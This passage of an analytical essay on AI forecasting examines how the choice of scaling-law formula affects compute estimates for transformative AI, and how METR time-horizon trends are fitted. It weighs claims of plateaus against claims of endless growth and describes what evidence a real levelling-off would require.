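4. If a model has to fool a human judge for K tokens, its excess loss must fall to 2.2φ/K.
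5. Inverting the loss law gives the compute at which that happens.

Epoch AI uses a median of 53 for φ, and its default range for K has a median of about 21,000 tokens. The excess loss must therefore fall to about 0.0055 nats. The results below are calculated from these medians and the published constants of the additive law.

| Constants | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
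| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 2.1 × 10^15 | 2.1 × 10^18 | 2.7 × 10^34 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 2.2 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^34 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 8 × 10^31 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 245 runs | 6 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^30 |

Replacing the rounded constants with the main refit lowers the estimate by a factor of about 330. Adding back the five unusual runs (2% of the data) that Besiroglu and colleagues left out lowers it by a further factor of roughly 30.

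The full simulation gives a similar shift. For its 2024 article *Now THIS is forecasting*, the research group Convergence Analysis reran Epoch AI's published code with each set of constants. With the main refit, the median compute requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044, and the probability of it arriving by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. Convergence Analysis warns that the code differs from Epoch AI's interactive model, so the size of the shift is more informative than the dates.

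At growth of 5 times a year, a factor of 100 would take 2.9 years rather than ten. The difference is probably because Epoch AI's simulation limits spending on a single run to a small share of world output, and also limits gains from algorithms and specialized hardware. By the 2040s, many of its simulated futures have reached some of those limits.

#### What the floor does here

The refit raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82, but this did not directly affect the compute estimates, because the target is defined as a distance above the floor. A fixed loss target would give very different results. The refit's target for human-level text is a loss of about 1.823. Under the original constants, a model would reach that loss with only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest training run it lists. The original target of about 1.699 is below the refit's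 floor, so under the refit no model could reach it.

The method therefore depends on the fitted floor being the real entropy of text. The refit's standard error for the floor is 0.03 nats, more than five times the distance the method must resolve. The compute estimates are also more than a billion times the compute used in the Chinchilla runs. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) lists the continuation of current scaling laws as one of the method's key assumptions.

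Epoch AI's simulation allows for errors in the constants by drawing the two exponents from normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.05. In the simplified calculation, raising β from 0.28 to 0.33 lowers the compute requirement by 2.8 orders of magnitude, and reducing β to 0.23 raises it by 4.0. The refit's effect is within that spread, but the simulation keeps the additive form throughout.

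Changing the form of the law has a much larger effect. With the rounded constants that Videau and colleagues obtained on SK-Grid, reaching an excess loss of 0.0055 takes about 5 × 10^33 FLOP under the additive law and about 2 × 10^43 under the coupled law.

### Is the choice of curve the main uncertainty?

One defence of compute forecasts is that rival curves differ little over the range that matters for the next few training runs, and the SK-Grid laws support this. Their estimates of the compute needed to reach a loss of 2.36, just beyond the largest run in the grid, differ by a factor of about 1.4, or ten weeks at the current growth rate. The gap is seven months about ten times beyond the grid, and reaches two years only at around a thousand times beyond it.

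*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the Chinchilla results against several kinds of perturbation and found the guidance on model size and data robust. This supports using the guidance to divide up a known compute budget, but it does not show how much compute a distant performance target needs.

A second defence is that other inputs are even less certain. Algorithmic progress is one. Epoch AI's model takes its baseline from computer vision, where better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. The two ends of that interval move apart by a factor of 3.4 each year. After 2.6 years they differ by a factor of 25, as much as the additive and coupled laws do in the two-year case, and after about four years by 146. For forecasts longer than that, uncertainty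 about algorithms can easily exceed the disagreements between fits in the first table. (An 80% interval and a pair of extreme fits are different kinds of range, so this is only a rough comparison.)

The target can matter even more. Epoch AI's 80% interval for K runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Under the additive law, moving from one end to the other changes the compute requirement by 11 to 13 orders of magnitude, compared with about two for the refit. Convergence Analysis also found large effects on the dates. It started from an interactive version of the model with a median of 2033. Making K ten times larger moved the median to 2057, and assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than ideal ones moved it to 2076.

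Even a simple correction can change a forecast more than the refit does. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI moves its estimates closer to 10^25 FLOP, multiplying the distance in orders of magnitude by 5/7. An estimate of 10^34 FLOP becomes about 10^31.4 FLOP.

So for the Direct Approach, the defence holds when the additive law is refitted. It is much weaker when the form of the law changes, because the additive and coupled forecasts differ by nearly ten orders of magnitude, which is close to the whole effect of the range for K. The two uncertainties also compound. Making K ten times larger requires an excess loss ten times smaller, which takes about 6 more orders of magnitude of compute under the additive law and 9.5 under the coupled law. Each tenfold increase in K thus widens the gap between the forecasts by another factor of more than 2,000.

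## What does the disagreement do to claims that progress is levelling off?

A fitted floor or ceiling is weak evidence that AI progress is levelling off, because the limit often comes from the formula rather than the data. In a well-known recent case, a sigmoid fitted to the length of tasks that AI models can complete implied a ceiling of roughly four hours. A new model reached about 12 hours a few months after the last model in that fit. Claims of endless growth based on an exponential fit have a similar weakness, because an exponential curve has no limit, whatever the data.

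### Three meanings of a plateau

People who say that progress is levelling off may mean any of three things:

1. The loss is getting close to its floor.
2. A score with a maximum, such as accuracy, is getting close to that maximum.
3. The best models have stopped becoming more capable.

The first two can be true while the third is false. A fitted loss floor depends on the formula (1.75 or 1.14 on SK-Grid), but even a floor known exactly would not limit what models can do. Long tasks consist of many steps, and small improvements on each step compound. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability s, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability sⁿ, and it succeeds half the time on tasks of length

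n = ln 2 / (−ln s)

| Accuracy on each step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

On a graph of step accuracy, the last three rows would look like a flat line just below 100%, even though task length grows a hundredfold. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) credits this point to a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues.

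The same could be true of loss. In the constructed example with a floor of 1.7, increasing compute from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss only from 2.03 to 1.93. If the error rate on each step were proportional to the loss above the floor, the model could complete tasks that are about 41% longer. That proportionality is only an assumption, but the example shows that a levelling loss curve is compatible with steady growth in ability.

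The third claim is hard to test because capability has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that both "improving exponentially" and "hitting the wall" require a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI. This is a good objection to claims that progress is slowing down or speeding up, since stretching the scale can turn one into the other. It matters less for claims that progress has stopped, because if new models do no better than old ones on any task, no change of scale will make them look better.

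### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, tests AI models on software tasks and estimates how long skilled people take on the same tasks. For each model, it fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon was a few seconds at most for GPT-2 in 2019 and about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

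Unlike the scaling laws in earlier sections, this trend is plotted against time instead of compute. Newer models usually have both more training compute and better training methods, and the trend does not separate the two. It could therefore slow just because spending grows more slowly.

Suppose compute were the only cause of the trend. If compute grows fivefold a year and the horizon doubles every seven months, the horizon grows as C^0.74, where C is compute. If compute growth then fell to 2.5 times a year, the horizon would double only about every 12 months. The trend would bend on a plot against release date even though it stayed straight on a plot against compute.

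### A sigmoid and an exponential fitted to the same models

Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to METR's estimates for 15 models that were the best available when they came out, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their curve is

h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date, σ is the standard sigmoid and γ is the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve has reached half its ceiling. They found that this point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

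METR's exponential fits the same data with an R² of 0.98 when it is fitted and scored on the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues instead compared the curves by mean squared error in raw time, which was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for the exponential. They do not state the unit, but it must be squared minutes, because all the horizons were under three hours. Typical errors were therefore about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential.

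The choice between minutes and logarithms largely decides which curve looks better:

| Miss | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 160 minutes, predicted 20% too high | 1,024 | 0.03 |
| Horizon of 4 minutes, predicted twice too high | 16 | 0.5 |
| Horizon of 2 seconds, predicted 100 times too high | 11 | 21 |

When error is measured in minutes, the newest models determine the fit and the oldest barely affect it. Missing two recent models by about 50 minutes each could account for the exponential's entire error. When error is measured in logarithms, a prediction that is off by a factor of two adds the same error for any model.

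METR reports that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which favours working in logarithms. For a horizon of 160 minutes, they would run from 80 to 320 minutes, so the difference between typical misses of 5 and 18 minutes is weak evidence about which curve is right.

#### The sigmoid's ceiling

The paper gives no figure for the ceiling, but its reported numbers imply a range. The sigmoid's mean squared error across 15 models is 27, so it cannot miss any of them by more than about 20 minutes. METR had put o3, released in April 2025, at 92 minutes and GPT-5, released that August, at 137 minutes. The inflection point lies between those dates, so the curve's height there is between 72 and 157 minutes. The ceiling is twice that height, or 2.4 to 5.2 hours. A curve that passes close to both models has a ceiling of about 3.7 hours.

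Going back in time, that curve halves about every three months. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about half a minute instead of 4 minutes, and GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second. These errors are tiny in minutes but enormous on a log scale. Whether the curve has an inflection point also depends on the scale, because the logarithm of a sigmoid bends downwards throughout.

#### METR's treatment of the sigmoid

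Ge and colleagues write that METR had considered a sigmoid and claimed that its inflection point was far in the future. The current version of METR's paper reports no such fit. In it, METR says that the early part of a sigmoid looks very similar to an exponential, and that without evidence of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict" when or if the horizon will plateau. METR also worried that a curve with more constants would overfit, since its data included only 12 frontier models.

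A short calculation supports METR's caution. Before the inflection point, a sigmoid nearly follows the exponential γ·e^x, where x = δ₁·d + δ₂. The ratio of the two is

γσ(x) / (γe^x) = 1 − h/γ

At a tenth of the ceiling, the sigmoid is only 10% below the exponential. At the inflection point, it is 50% below, which is about the size of METR's error bars. Measuring a single model could hardly reveal a coming plateau before that point, and measuring several could reveal it only slightly earlier.

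### What later models showed

The first new evidence was METR's estimate of a 4 hour 49 minute horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, based on the same set of about 170 tasks that the sigmoid was fitted to. That is above the curve's most likely ceiling, but the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, so this estimate alone was not enough to rule out the curve.

METR then moved to a suite of about 230 tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Horizons from different suites are not strictly comparable. In a note from March 2026, METR also examined how much its estimates depend on the analysis:

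| Analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12.0 hours |
| Other reasonable success curves | Down to about 8 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Correction for noisy task lengths | About 8.4 hours, possibly as low as 4.8 |

All of these are above 3.7 hours, and only the most extreme correction gives a value within the possible range for the sigmoid's ceiling. The sigmoid therefore almost certainly levelled off too early.

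Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on METR's plot when updates ended in May 2026, had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so a more precise figure would mean little. A real plateau at 20 or 30 hours could go undetected with these tasks.

The original exponential was also too low. In the nine months after METR's paper, the horizon grew about sixfold, whereas doubling every seven months would have multiplied it by only 2.4. The later models' results are evidence against an early ceiling, but they don't show that growth follows one fixed exponential.

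#### What Ge and colleagues claimed

Ge and colleagues are cautious about their forecast. They want to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, but consider continued exponential growth plausible. They acknowledge that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that comparing curves fitted to different error measures is unfair. *Position*, a version for the ICML 2026 conference, makes the same argument under a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

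They also proposed a more detailed model, in which the horizon is the product of a base ability and a boost from reasoning, the step-by-step thinking that developers began training into models in 2024. Each part follows its own sigmoid, with a fitted inflection point of November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. This model and METR's exponential give similar horizons until about July 2026 and then separate, so only newer models can test it properly.

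With horizons measured in minutes, this model had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. A version with exponentials in place of the sigmoids had an error of 2,875, even though it includes a single exponential as a special case and so could have matched METR's error. Ge and colleagues fitted both versions to success rates on individual tasks, not to the horizons, so these errors are weak evidence of which formula suits the horizons best.

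The model rests on the reasonable idea that several technologies that each level off can together produce long-lasting growth, as long as new ones keep arriving. The question then becomes whether another advance as large as reasoning will come, rather than what shape the curve has. Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts in the field.

### Four trends that fit equally well

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's newer suite, estimating the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. It then compared four trends in ability over time. The linear trend means exponential growth in the horizon, the quadratic trend and the fitted power law mean faster-than-exponential growth, and the saturating trend has a ceiling. All four predicted success on individual tasks about equally well.

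| Trend in ability | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

A METR researcher replied that the linear trend or a slightly faster power law would probably fit better if models going back to 2019 were included. Adding the older models produced a visible kink that no single smooth trend fitted well, but the four trends still had similar scores.

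Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trends by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each trend to the earliest models, measured the trend's errors on models released within the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. Three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described those three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep.

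This is good evidence that these measures had not levelled off by early 2026. It is weaker evidence against a coming plateau, because none of the eight trends had a ceiling. The three measures also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes models easier to train. The fourth measure, based on machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

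### The predicted end of gains from routed models

A formula can also predict that a particular method will stop producing gains. A routed model, or mixture of experts, contains many alternative blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them, so developers can add parameters without adding much computation per token.

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, studied such models across five orders of magnitude in size. In simplified form, with X as the number of experts and N as the size of the model without the extra experts, their law is

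ln L = a·ln N + b·ln X + c·ln N·ln X + d

The effect of adding experts depends on b + c·ln N, where N is the model's size. The fitted b is negative, so extra experts lower the loss, but c is positive, so they help less as the model grows. The benefit falls to zero when ln N reaches −b/c, and beyond that size the law predicts that extra experts raise the loss.

This law makes the benefit a straight line in ln N, so any decline in the benefit across the runs produces an endpoint where the line crosses zero. A curve in which the benefit shrank by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in size could look similar over the same runs and never reach zero.

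A comparison in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) shows that the law also has no term for the amount of training data. If models grow while their data stay fixed, part of the shrinking benefit may come from a worsening shortage of data.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024) added both the number of training tokens, D, and the granularity, G, which is how many smaller experts replace each full-sized one:

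L = E + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here γ is a fitted exponent and the other constants are specific to this law. It implies that the advantage of routed models over ordinary ones grows with scale, which is the opposite of the earlier prediction. Finer experts helped almost equally at every amount of data, so the law has no interaction between G and D. In practice, a granularity of 8 worked best, because at 16 the routing overhead outweighed the gains.

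The lack of an endpoint also comes partly from the formula. Raising G multiplies the size penalty by the same factor at every N, which is equivalent to enlarging the model by a fixed proportion. Under this law, that benefit cannot disappear as models grow, whichever runs the law is fitted to.

Later experiments are more informative than either formula. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) cites large case studies, including one with models of more than 50 billion parameters, in which routed models matched or beat ordinary ones while using similar or less active compute. These results support the richer law at the sizes tested but do not show that the advantage continues at every size.

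### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

A fitted ceiling can also be right. In reinforcement learning, the score of a single training run often rises, slows down and levels off. In terms of compute, the sigmoid in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how sharply the score rises. The main alternative is a power law that approaches a ceiling, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a fitted constant.

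A power law fitted to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score, but the actual run levelled off near 0.65. The power law gave the right ceiling only when it was fitted to late data, such as from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

The two formulas agree at high compute. When C is much larger than C_mid, the sigmoid is approximately

R ≈ A − (A − R₀)·(C_mid/C)^B

which is the power law with D = (A − R₀)·C_mid^B. The power law failed because the early part of the run was still speeding up, and this formula can only slow down. To match the early points, it needed a ceiling that was much too high.

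A formula with no ceiling can also look accurate over a limited range of compute. The sigmoid and the straight line in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* both had an average R² above 0.99. Their forecasts for mathematics were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute, while those for coding and planning varied more. The table shows why a test over such a short range can't distinguish the two formulas. It assumes that B = 1 and that the line is straight in the logarithm of compute and touches the sigmoid at its midpoint. Each figure is a fraction of the distance from R₀ to A.

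| Compute relative to C_mid | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 85% |
| 10 | 91% | 108% |
| 100 | 99% | 165% |

Even a correct ceiling applies only to one model and training method. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), describes how the same research, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, separates changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only help a model reach it faster. A larger routed model surpassed an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A ceiling of 0.65 for one run therefore does not imply that the next model will level off there.

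### Claims of endless growth

Forecasts of unlimited growth deserve the same scrutiny as claims that progress is levelling off. An exponential fitted to METR's data has no ceiling because the formula does not allow one. The reanalysis with four trends also tried a formula in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. Fitting it to the data barely changed that date from the researcher's starting assumption, so the data provided almost no evidence about it.

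The estimated rate of progress depends as much on the measure as on the fitted curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defined the horizon as the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual 50% horizon over the same period. At those rates, the two horizons would grow by factors of about 80 and 3.4 a year, respectively.

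Part of the faster growth may come from the geometry of the new measure. METR's success curves become straight lines when plotted as log-odds against log time. If a model's line has intercept a₁ and slope −b₁, and the human line has a₂ and −b₂, they cross at

ln t = (a₁ − a₂)/(b₁ − b₂)

As the two slopes become more alike, the crossing point moves towards infinity, even if the model's success rate on each task improves only slightly. The human line is also questionable. METR's participants were paid to work for up to eight hours but had a 50% horizon of only about 1.5 hours, and METR thinks its payment scheme led many of them to give up early.

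The same proportional increase in task length may not always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the time horizon has grown exponentially, but a period of fast growth could partly reflect models moving through the range where difficulty hardly changes.

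The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, which criticised Ge and colleagues' sigmoid, accepts that every exponential must end but argues that analysts tend to predict the end too early. When there is no good explanation of what drives a trend, the post recommends assuming that the trend will last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is then T/(T + t). By this rule, rapid AI progress that has lasted seven years has a 22% chance of ending within the next two.

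This rule is a useful check on overconfident predictions of a plateau, but the estimate it gives depends on when the trend began. If the relevant trend is the faster one that started with reasoning models in September 2024, it was less than two years old when the post appeared in May 2026. Under the rule, its chance of ending within two years would then be a little over half.

### What would be evidence of a real plateau?

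For loss, the best evidence would be a floor that stays the same as runs get larger. Take three runs whose compute rises by the same factor each time, with losses L₁, L₂ and L₃. If they follow an offset power law, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same factor at each step, so

E = (L₁·L₃ − L₂²)/(L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂)

In the constructed example, the losses at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP are 3.000, 2.620 and 2.352, and the formula recovers the true floor of 1.7. Researchers can repeat this with the next three runs. If the estimate keeps falling as they add larger runs, the floor is probably a product of the formula. The estimate needs very precise measurements, though, because an error of 0.01 in the middle loss would move it from 1.7 to 1.5.

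A complete stop in capability progress would show up fairly quickly on a good test. If each measured horizon has independent error bars of a factor of two, the ratio of two measurements has an error of about a factor of 2.7. If the trend had been doubling every seven months, the gap between the trend and the measurements would exceed that error about ten months after a stop. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, it would take about six months. A slowdown would take longer to detect, and so would a stop if errors are as large as those for Claude Opus 4.5.

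The test must also have enough difficult tasks. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and a statistician who works with METR estimated that people had completed only about five of the 30 longest under timed conditions. When models solve nearly everything in a suite, their scores stop rising even if the models are still improving. A convincing plateau would have to appear on tasks that models still often fail but capable people can do.

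To show that progress is levelling off, a slowdown would also have to persist while developers continue to increase compute and improve their methods, since otherwise it might only reflect lower spending. It should also appear in several kinds of task, because progress could stop in one field while continuing in another. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

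Finally, a curve with a ceiling should predict the performance of later models better than its rivals do. As with the forecast of GPT-4's loss, the test is most convincing if researchers publish the fitted ceiling and the competing forecasts before those models appear. They should then score all the forecasts on the same scale, over several generations of models.
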